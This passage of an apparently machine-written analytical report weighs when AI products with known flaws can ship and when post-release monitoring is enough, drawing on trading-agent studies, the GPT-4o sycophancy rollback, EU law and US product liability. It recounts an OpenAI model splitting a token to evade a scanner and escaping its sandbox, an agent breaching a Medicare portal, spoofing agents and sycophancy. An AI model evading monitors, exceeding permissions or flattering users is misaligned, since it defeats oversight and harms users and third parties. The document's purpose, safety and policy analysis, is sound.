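These limits are much more reliable when they are enforced outside the model than when they are written in its instructions. If a $200 spending cap is only written in the prompt, the model may ignore it, or text on a malicious web page may override it. A payment system that rejects any spending above $200 enforces the cap regardless of the model's output.

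Published designs often lack such limits. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examined the code of seven academic trading agents and found none that enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Two ran model-written code without a sandbox. The paper describing one agent, QuantAgent, included a risk-control component that was missing from the released code. A company might add limits before connecting one of these research prototypes to real money, but a buyer should still test whether a promised limit exists.

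Training a model to refuse harmful requests is another way to remove a capability, but only from that model. *TradeGauntlet* asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to design spoofing strategies that would evade detection, and it refused in all 240 rounds. An ordinary search program still found such strategies.

### Hazards nobody foresaw

The Medicare breach would have been hard to prevent with a limit set in advance. OpenAI could have restricted the agent to a list of approved websites, but that list might well have included the portal, since the portal exists to provide Medicare statistics. A rule against running commands on other people's servers would have been more useful, but someone would have had to foresee that an agent might try it.

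Limits can also fail in circumstances their designers didn't expect. On the morning of the Citigroup error, a feed of market prices was unavailable. The soft block that should have displayed the basket's total value instead showed a message that the value could not be found, and the trader could continue. The trading system further along rejected several orders because of missing data. Rejecting orders that can't be checked is the safer default, since one of them may be the order the limit exists to stop, but it means a broken data feed would halt honest trading too.

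A limit can also create a hazard, as the stop-loss did in the simulated market. Developers therefore need to test limits under unusual conditions and with many copies of the agent running at once. FINRA advises firms to check whether their limits would stop mistaken orders in different scenarios. Developers can then use monitoring to find failures that these tests missed and correct the limits.

### Rules that check too little

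A gate that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several actions. The six small orders in *TradeGauntlet* passed a rule that would have rejected one order of the same total size. Citigroup's staff also split an order that exceeded the exchange's limit, though for an innocent reason. In London, the firm had limits on each order in a basket but no hard limit on the basket as a whole.

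One remedy is to check totals as well, over an hour or a day and across all of a customer's accounts. But this requires up-to-date records from every system the agent uses, and a manipulator can still split trades between brokers. The developer also has to decide which actions belong together, because a purchase and a cancellation a minute apart may be parts of one scheme or two unrelated decisions.

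Requiring confirmation from another source has a similar weakness, because one news site may copy another. In the simulated market, the requirement worked well as long as the false headline had only one source. When half of the 400 agents wrongly treated the headline as confirmed, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The freeze and the loss limit still prevented a crash in that case, because they depended on prices and positions, not on whether the news was true.

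### Lost usefulness

Tighter limits usually stop more harm and also more legitimate use. Across several searches in *TradeGauntlet*, limiting an account's orders to twice the quantity normally available at the best price reduced the best evasive strategy's benefit by roughly 37% to 44%. A limit half that size reduced it by 59% to 67%, but shut large market makers out almost completely. It also left a program designed to buy shares gradually with about 20 percentage points less of its order filled. The reductions in benefit are rough because they compare the best results from different searches. They were smaller when only orders near the best price could move the market.

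Halts have a similar drawback. In the simulated market, the freeze after a sharp fall stopped 400 agents based on Google's model an average of 2.4 times an hour when nothing was wrong. A less sensitive trigger reduced this to 1.5 times an hour and still kept the fall close to what it would have been without agents.

A gate moves the cost of false alarms from reviewers to users. The trading agent from the earlier example takes 10 million actions and causes $100,000 of harm a day. Suppose a gate stops 90% of the violations but also rejects 1% of harmless actions, and each wrong rejection costs the customer $1. The gate then prevents $90,000 of harm a day but costs customers about $100,000. If it rejects only 0.1% of harmless actions, the cost falls to $10,000 and the gate is clearly worthwhile.

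The developer may see this differently, because spoofing hurts other traders while rejected orders annoy its own customers. It therefore has a reason to loosen a limit that benefits the market as a whole. A firm can also loosen a limit for a sensible reason and then leave it loose. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that would suspend an order from 5% to 15%. According to the FCA, nobody reviewed the change until after the error in May 2022, and the firm then restored the 5% limit within four days.

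Some exceptions are necessary, so it matters who can grant them. Under the European Commission's rules, a firm may submit an order that its own limits have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for a specific trade. Its risk staff must check the order, and a designated person must authorise it. This process takes longer than dismissing a pop-up, but a firm that sets its limits well should rarely need it.

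## Conditions under which a product should not ship

A developer that releases a product with a known weakness and relies on monitoring is assuming that the harm will leave a trace, that the monitor will flag it, and that somebody will then stop or repair the harm. Strength in one of these steps can sometimes make up for weakness in another. For example, a slow review may be good enough if people can restore whatever the system deletes. But a fast response doesn't help if the monitor never receives the relevant records.

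### What monitoring needs in order to compensate

Monitoring can work only if the harm leaves a signal and the signal reaches the monitor. An insider who buys an ETF that holds the target's shares, instead of the shares themselves, leaves little in the records that investigators usually check. With AI, the signal may also be visible only to another company. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes supply chains in which one firm develops a model, another hosts it and a third builds the application. The application's maker sees how people use it, but often expects privacy from the host. If a model gives dangerous advice inside another company's health app, its developer may never find out. Nothing can trigger a response without a signal, so this failure alone is enough to rule out relying on monitoring.

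The monitor's recall must hold up after users, or the system itself, adapt to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such safeguards are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them, and that monitoring can become unreliable if developers use a monitor's scores to train the system.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so that the scanner would not detect the whole string. The model described this method in its reasoning,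 so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught it.

Adaptation matters more when someone has a reason to evade the monitor. When an assistant deletes the wrong file by accident, no one is trying to hide the error, so the developer can trust the recall measured in tests, provided the tests resemble real use. If a fraudster can find a reliable way past the monitor and repeat it, recall for that fraud falls to zero, and this alone rules out relying on monitoring. In less extreme cases, the developer should assume recall is lower than the tests showed when estimating residual harm.

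A product that relies on monitoring for safety should not ship unless operators can respond before harm occurs or people can undo the harm afterwards. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* observes that monitoring offers limited protection when it detects problems too late, or when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. Compensation is a weaker remedy than reversing the harm, because the developer must find the victims, and money does not restore somebody's health or make a leaked secret private again.

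A product with a known weakness should not ship if the harm it could cause cannot be undone and the response would come too slowly to prevent it. Neither condition is enough on its own to rule out release. When both hold, monitoring can only reduce repeat harm by prompting a repair or a withdrawal, which is a poor reason to release the product, since the developer could make the repair beforehand.

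A product should not ship unless someone will still be able to stop or recall it after release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a hazard may remain after it is detected if nobody has usable authority to intervene. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, lists what a developer can do after release: block certain users, limit how often they use the model, remove features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. Each of these requires control over access to the model.

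A developer can lose practical control even over a model it hosts, because customers come to depend on it. An emergency service, for example, cannot switch to something else in an hour. *Deployment Corrections* therefore recommends arranging fallback options and putting the right to restrict access into contracts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that stopping an AI agent also means stopping any work it has handed to other agents. If nobody can stop the product, violations will continue even after monitoring detects them, and this alone is enough reason not to ship it.

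Finally, the harm done before anyone notices must be tolerable. If monitoring catches one violation in seven, about seven will have happened on average by the first catch. That may be acceptable for bad refunds, but not for poisonings. No monitor can prevent harm that happens before the first catch, so failing this condition is also enough by itself to rule out release. The *AI RMF*, a framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly advises developers to stop deployment where catastrophic risks are present, even if no harm has occurred yet.

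| Condition | Does its failure alone rule out reliance on monitoring? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The harm leaves a signal that reaches the monitor | Yes | Inference from the market studies and from Stein and colleagues on who holds usage data |
| Recall holds when users or the system adapt | Only if someone can evade the monitor repeatedly | Published in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*; the limit to repeated evasion is an inference |
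| The response is faster than the harm | Only if nobody can undo the harm | Published in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* |
| People can undo or compensate for the harm | Only if the response is also too slow | Inference from the arithmetic of residual harm |
| Someone can stop or recall the product | Yes | Published in *Deployment Corrections* and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* |
| The harm before first notice is tolerable | Yes | Inference, consistent with NIST on catastrophic risk |

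All the answers in the middle column are inferences. The published sources explain why each factor matters but do not combine the factors into this test.

Most real products meet these conditions only partly, and the shortfalls compound. If a developer needs monitoring to avert 90% of the harm, then coverage, recall, and the share of flagged harm that people can stop or undo would have to average about 97%. If each were 80%, monitoring would avert only about half of the harm.

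### Redesign, restrict, withhold

The developer should first look for a redesign that removes the harmful behaviour or makes it much rarer, since that helps no matter how poor the monitor is. Even *Deployment Corrections*, a paper on what to do after release, accepts that good engineering practice is to design hazards out rather than respond to accidents.

If a redesign fails or would ruin the product, the developer should narrow access or permissions. Most of the restrictions in *Deployment Corrections* work just as well before release: fewer users, fewer actions per hour, disabled features and prohibited uses.

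The developer then estimates the residual harm, counting monitoring as a reduction only to the extent that the conditions hold. If the residual harm is still unacceptable, the developer should withhold the product until there is a change, such as a better redesign or a new way to reverse the damage. The order of these steps comes from safety engineering, and NIST's advice to stop at unacceptable risk supports withholding the product. Giving monitoring no credit when a decisive condition fails is an inference.

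The principle of "redesign first" has a cost limit. A developer should not spend $2 million on a redesign to prevent $1,000 of harm a year when a cheap restriction would do. But it should compare those costs before assuming that monitoring will take care of the problem.

A developer should use pessimistic figures when the harm could be serious. An audit of unflagged sessions may show only that recall, the share of harmful sessions that monitoring flags, is between 2% and 44%. The developer should then assume 2%, because assuming 44% saves it money while other people bear the harm if that figure is too high.

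### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

NIST deliberately does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk. It expects the level to depend on the use, change over time, and reflect laws and the norms of companies, industries, communities and policymakers. Where no guidelines exist, it tells organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves, which in practice often leaves the decision to the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* similarly observed that companies could mostly rely on their own judgement when GPT-4 was released. It contrasted this with a proposal by Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that regulators should make companies "prove that they're going to do no harm" before release.

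Taken literally, Kak's standard would block nearly every product, because no finite number of tests can prove that the risk is zero. But letting the developer decide how much risk is acceptable is also flawed, because the developer earns the revenue while others may suffer the harm.

People also disagree about the size of the risk. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis. Insurers can price car insurance from past accidents, but there is no comparable set of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

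This objection is strong against a numerical limit on the risk of human extinction, but much weaker against a limit on a known flaw that testers have counted. If a trading agent spoofs in three of every 1,000 test runs, the developer can start from that rate, though the rate in actual use may differ.

It would be sensible to divide decisions about acceptable risk according to who would bear the harm. Customers can accept a risk to their own money or files if the developer explains it honestly, but they cannot accept one on behalf of other people, so a regulator or legislature should set the limit for harm to outsiders. People would still dispute that limit, but whoever set it would not profit from making it generous.

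### A coding assistant in a sandbox

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes deletes files that nobody asked it to touch. It works on a copy of the customer's project, inside a sandbox with no internet access, and a person reviews its changes before they enter the real project.

Every deletion appears in the list of changes. The real files stay intact until the review. If the reviewer misses something, the customer can restore an earlier version. The developer hosts the model and can withdraw it. The likely harm before anyone notices the problem is some wasted work. The developer should still try to fix the habit, but can reasonably ship the assistant with monitoring in the meantime.

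A decision to ship that relies on a sandbox is sound only if the sandbox holds. OpenAI told its long-running internal model to post the results of a coding benchmark only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public website GitHub, and the model followed those instructions instead. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then published its method.

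OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. A competing company's model also used the method and credited the source. This leak helped other researchers, but if the model had published a customer's password or unreleased code, closing the submission would not have made that information secret again. A developer therefore has to retest the sandbox whenever it installs a more capable or more persistent model.

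The verdict also applies only to deletions. If the assistant were instead known to write code with subtle security holes, a reviewer might approve one and attackers might exploit it a year later. The same sandbox and reviewer would provide much less protection, because the flaw would be hard to detect and the harm hard to reverse.

### A trading agent with a live account

Gopinath notes that a response that is harmless as advice can have real consequences once the system can start a payment itself. The same is true of the spoofing agent's output once a broker connects the agent to a live account.

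A monitor could detect the flaw from the agent's orders and reasoning, and the broker can switch the agent off. But the false price harms other traders within seconds, before anyone can review an alert, and the harm is practically irreversible because the broker could hardly find and repay everyone affected. Monitoring therefore cannot compensate for this flaw. An agent that keeps learning from its profits might also learn to evade the monitor.

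The developer should therefore retrain the agent and test it again. If it still spoofs, the broker could limit it to *immediate-or-cancel* orders, which trade at once or are cancelled. Spoofing depends on orders that stay visible long enough to mislead other traders, so this restriction would remove the usual method. The agent would often get slightly worse prices, because it could no longer wait for another trader to accept its price. It could still push up a closing price with large purchases, so the broker would also need to cap the size of its orders.

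Another option is to let the agent only propose trades, but this would do little against spoofing. A customer who sees a proposal to buy 5,000 shares has no way to know that the agent plans to cancel the order. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a person should verify financial transactions before they take effect, but they doubt that this would work at high volume.

In the illustrative residual-harm example, monitoring alone would leave about $82,000 of harm a day, while monitoring an agent redesigned to commit 90% fewer violations would leave about $8,000. If a regulator set the acceptable level at $10,000, only the redesigned agent could ship. If no redesign or restriction brought the harm below that level, the broker should not connect the agent to live accounts, but could still offer it as a research tool that cannot send orders.

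### A dangerous model that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. Suppose such a model can find and exploit flaws in the software that hospitals use. The developer has trained it to refuse requests to do so, but users can undo this with further training.

Stein and colleagues explain that usage data becomes hard to collect when individuals and small companies run a model on private hardware. *Deployment Corrections* excludes downloadable models from its framework because its restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model has been downloaded. The developer would have no reliable way to detect problems and could not recall the copies. Either limitation alone would keep monitoring from preventing further harm, so the estimate of residual harm should not assume that monitoring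 will reduce it.

The developer could try to train a model without the dangerous skill, then check whether further training restores it. Or it could keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service to hospitals and security companies it has vetted. If neither option is enough, the developer should not publish the weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that this achieves little. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that downloadable models trail the best private ones by only months, so restrictions gain little time and burden people who have done nothing wrong. They also want defenders to have good tools.

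Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a new model should be compared with what is already available. If anyone can download an equally dangerous model today, one more adds little harm, and the rule may allow its release. But delaying the first model of its kind by a few months may give hospitals enough time to repair the flaws it can find. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that evaluations before release could give defenders more time to prepare. A downloadable model without dangerous skills can ship without monitoring, because it has no serious known weakness to compensate for.

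### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

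OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. No test before release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called wrong.

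| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Release begins |
| Friday, April 25 | Release is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI recognises the problem and changes the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Return to the previous version begins and takes about 24 hours |

The response was fast, especially compared with the 54 days that passed before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. The company still hosted the model, had an older version ready and could change the instructions within hours. Supporters of release with monitoring can fairly count it as a success.

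OpenAI's rollback of the GPT-4o update fixed later conversations, but it came too late for anyone who had already quit a job, stopped a treatment or confronted a relative on the model's advice. ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). If one in 100,000 had acted on harmful advice in the few days before the rollback, that would be 5,000 people. The true number is unknown and may be far lower.

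The ratings also did not reveal the problem. People often like being agreed with, so a more harmful answer could earn more approval, and a monitor that tracked approval would have recorded the flaw as an improvement.

Delaying the GPT-4o update would have done little harm, because users already had a working version of the model. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the metrics look good. In effect, OpenAI is now dealing with the problem through redesign instead of monitoring.

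### Harms that appear only in use

OpenAI argues for early release in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work, to arrive as a sudden leap. On that view, it makes sense to treat today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, so OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safer and society has time to adapt. It therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

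Stein and colleagues argue that testing before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because those effects depend on how people use it and which tools they connect to it. They compare AI with medicines and transport. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors drugs after approval and can add warnings or withdraw them, and accident investigations have sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries.

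Narayanan and Kapoor also think that analysis before release suits AI poorly. They favour *resilience*, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For cyberattacks, this includes faster software fixes and payments to people who report flaws. For biological weapons, it includes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other biological material.

Monitoring after release is a reasonable way to deal with harms that nobody has foreseen. More testing before release would not reveal every way millions of people will use a product, and a rule requiring complete knowledge before release would ban every product.

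A developer that already knows about a weakness may still need real users to learn how often it causes harm, but a small trial can answer that. Drug companies must likewise test a drug before they can sell it, and monitoring comes in addition to those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect that a robot that steals paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be immediately shut down and redesigned.

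Resilience reduces the harm from each failure, so it can justify a different decision about whether to ship a product. But a developer should count only defences that exist. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe governments' record on resilience as underwhelming, and say that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

### The cost of delay

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025) that when people can learn about harms only through real use, society should generally adopt AI faster, because it then gets the benefits and discovers the harms sooner. The argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. His examples, as summarised in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, include misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement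 of workers, which no laboratory could measure in advance.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) also assumes that society learns about the risks over time, but finds that adoption should be gradual. It adds that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. The two models differ in how society learns, so neither settles how fast a particular product should reach the market.

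The developer should count the benefits lost by delaying release. Suppose the trading agent benefits its customers by $30,000 a day and a redesign takes 60 days. If the developer releases the agent unchanged and it still causes $82,000 of harm a day despite monitoring, the net loss is $52,000 a day compared with waiting. If the benefit were $200,000 a day, waiting would cost about $7 million over the 60 days, and a comparison of costs and benefits would favour immediate release. The other traders would still lose $82,000 a day and get nothing in return. Whether the customers' gain justifies that loss is a question of fairness that cannot be settled by comparing total costs and benefits.

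Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay is mainly about government restrictions. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic processes. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption, but after the restrictions ended, it became the basis of online banking and shopping.

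These objections hardly apply to a company that holds back its own trading agent, because the company has seen the agent spoof in tests and the agent's own orders would do the harm. They are stronger against a law restricting downloadable models, because criminals would do the harm and honest users would lose a useful tool. Such a law therefore needs better evidence than a developer needs to postpone its own product.

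### What staged release teaches

A developer can also start with a few users and expand as it learns. Gans (2024), a commentary, supports this approach, calling for small experiments while the damage can still be limited and for ways to make adoption more reversible. A gradual release is the best answer to an old problem in technology policy, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* credits to the historian of science David Collingridge. People at first know too little about a technology's harms to control them well, and by the time they know enough, the technology has spread and is harder to control.

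Staged release worked well for OpenAI's long-running internal model, which only a limited group inside the company could use. After the model broke out of its sandbox and evaded the scanner, OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that checks the whole course of a session and can pause it.

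OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier incidents with these changes in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

The case supports the decision rule as much as it supports early release. OpenAI limited access from the start, could stop the model, and redesigned it before restoring access instead of just monitoring it more closely. But learning from one limited release did not mean that the company was monitoring equally well elsewhere. It published this account on July 20, 2026, a month after another of its agents had entered the Medicare portal and before its security team had documented that breach.

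Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, worried that the company's statement on safety subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In the statement, however, OpenAI accepts that the risks of some future models may outweigh their benefits. It suggests releasing such models only to trusted users or in constrained settings, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. OpenAI does not specify how much evidence would justify choosing those options.

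A small release also reveals little about rare harms. Suppose 1,000 people use a product 20 times a day for 30 days, and no harm is found in those 600,000 uses. Even if the uses are independent and no harm was overlooked, the true rate could still be as high as one in 200,000. At 10 million uses a day, that would mean 50 harmful events daily. A trial with ten trading agents also would not reveal a crash that happens only when 400 of them sell at once. The developer can expand in steps and check at each one, but before it starts expanding, it should decide what result would make it stop, because stopping would disappoint fewer customers at that point.

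## How law and company policy hold products back

A developer can decide what result would make it stop a release, then change its mind when it gets that result. The law sometimes takes this choice away. The EU's AI Act bans some products and will require developers of others to reduce risks through design before they turn to other measures. US courts can make a manufacturer pay for harm that a safer design would have prevented. For the most capable models, however, developers still decide most releases under their own policies.

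### Products that the EU bans

Article 5 of the AI Act bans companies from selling or using AI for certain practices in the EU. The original bans took effect on February 2, 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes them as covering manipulation, exploitation, and social control or surveillance. Violating a ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Chapter II*, a guide on an independent website about the Act.

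According to the guide, the bans apply whatever safeguards a company uses. That fairly describes the original bans, but not two that legislators added in 2026, which cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These two bans took effect on December 2, 2026, and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, make no exception for systems already on the market.

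Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a developer breaks the new bans if it designs a system to produce such material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the safeguards are inadequate. The safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

This rule comes close to prohibiting developers from releasing a system with a known weakness on the promise that they will monitor it. The regulation's preamble lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard, along with cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its outputs. But a developer could hardly rely on detection alone, because software that detects an image only after a user has made it does not prevent its creation.

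The regulation is more lenient about recall than the decision rule for releasing products with known weaknesses, under which a developer gets no credit for monitoring a product it can't recall. Under the regulation, how much a developer must do to correct misuse depends on what is reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it published the system as open source. A company that has let people download an image generator therefore has to do less than one that runs it on its own website.

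Developers of downloadable models must still prevent foreseeable misuse, but only misuse that requires no "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether further training that removes a model's refusals would count as significant.

A year after the original bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Companies may have complied, or authorities may not have looked hard for violations. The forum says the power to enforce the bans is spread across many authorities.

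### Design first, from December 2027

For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, Article 9 follows much the same order as safety engineering. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, developers must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If they cannot eliminate a risk, they must add mitigation and control measures where appropriate. They must also give the organisations that use the system the information they need.

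Developers must test a high-risk system before release, against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. A company that set a limit of one failure per 1,000 runs could not measure three per 1,000 and then decide that this was acceptable. The remaining risk must be "acceptable" both for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 does not define "acceptable", so a developer may have a lot of freedom to set a generous threshold. It also covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce. Read literally, the article leaves out dangers that nobody knows how to reduce, which are the ones where withholding the product matters most.

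The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. They must follow a documented plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. The data are used to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and to find risks that the developer missed. Neither article allows a developer to monitor a risk instead of reducing it through design where that is feasible.

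Legislators postponed Article 9 in 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table gives the current dates, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and the original dates, from Cooley.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 5, bans on abusive sexual material | None | December 2, 2026 |
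| Article 72, monitoring | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Article 9, stand-alone systems such as hiring tools | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 9, AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The duty to monitor formally took effect before the duty to design safely, but it applies to few systems so far because legislators also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

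The transition rules could also discourage redesign. A developer that starts selling a hiring tool before December 2, 2027 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting Article 9, but a significant change to the design brings the full requirements into force. A developer that knows about a flaw could therefore avoid a lot of work by not fixing it, although it might still face claims under other laws, such as those against discrimination.

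Article 9 would probably not apply to the trading agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit and insurance decisions but not share trading.

### A tyre with a clear warning

In the United States, the law on dangerous products comes largely from court decisions. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is an influential but non-binding summary of that law by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.

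Most US courts require an injured person who sues to identify a specific alternative design that was available when the company sold the product, according to *Fixing Failure to Warn* (Twerski and Henderson, 2015). The person must also prove that the product was not reasonably safe without the alternative, and that the alternative would have prevented or reduced the injury. Twerski and Henderson, who helped write the *Restatement*, mention exceptions for products that break safety regulations or defeat their own purpose.

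Courts have also had to decide whether a good warning can make up for a dangerous design. In the Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the mechanic Roberto Martinez was injured when a 16-inch tyre he was fitting to a 16.5-inch wheel exploded. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker flying through the air. Martinez argued that a stronger wire in the tyre's edge would have prevented the explosion, and did not claim that the warning was inadequate.

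Goodrich's competitors had adopted the stronger wire by the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after it made Martinez's tyre. In 1976, one of the companies that later merged to form Goodrich had blown up a mismatched tyre in a test whose stated purpose was to gather evidence for lawsuits. A jury found Martinez's tyre defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict.

The dissenting judges thought the warning was enough to make the tyre reasonably safe, and pointed out that few people had reported accidents with tyres that carried this label. The majority agreed that this evidence was relevant but left the jury to weigh it. They followed the *Restatement*, which holds that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". People may not see a warning, may not be paying attention, or may have little reason to obey it.

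The *Restatement*'s rule concerns warnings, but much of its reasoning also applies to monitoring. A monitor may miss the problem, and its reviewers may be busy or respond too late. If a reasonable redesign would have prevented an injury, a court that rejected Goodrich's defence should not give much more weight to a developer's reliance on alerts. A good monitor that blocks actions automatically might deserve more credit, since it works more like part of the design.

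AI developers often have a safer alternative available. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for instance, it still had the previous version, which customers were already using. It would be much harder to prove that the alternative would have prevented a particular injury, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

The test helps little where no safer design exists. Under Texas law, a product with no safer alternative is not unreasonably dangerous. Twerski and Henderson add that US courts do not hold companies liable merely for selling an unreasonably dangerous category of product. Under design law, a company can therefore be liable for refusing to redesign a product, but seldom for selling one it should have withheld. A court might treat a hosted model as a different kind of product from a downloadable one, rather than as a safer design of the same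 product.

### When software counts as a product

All of this applies to an AI system only if a court accepts that it is a product. The lawyers Berbari and Laws explain that the *Restatement* defines a product mainly as tangible property, and that US courts have traditionally treated software as a service or information.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

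Under the directive, a product also remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The developer of a hosted model therefore cannot easily deny responsibility for a defect by arguing that it appeared after release. Developers that can still repair their products keep more responsibility for them, which is sensible but does little to encourage developers to retain control.

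The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. If a coding assistant deletes someone's family photographs, the developer may have to pay for recovering them. The developer owes nothing for files the person can restore free of charge from a backup, and the directive does not cover the loss of files used for work.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts it with JPMorgan's terms, under which customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. The traders who buy at a spoofed price could not claim under the directive either, though they might be able to under other laws.

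The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), it is still unresolved who should pay for harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. The Medicare breach was such a case, since OpenAI never intended to release the model that caused it.

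### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI let users talk to AI characters, including invented companions. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, and that the company had designed it to keep users engaged, without adequate protection for children.

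In May 2025, the court refused the company's request to dismiss the defective design claim and rejected the argument that software can never be a product, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling went. According to the National Law Review, the court determined that the chatbot was a product because the claims focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises companies on their defence, describes the question as still open.

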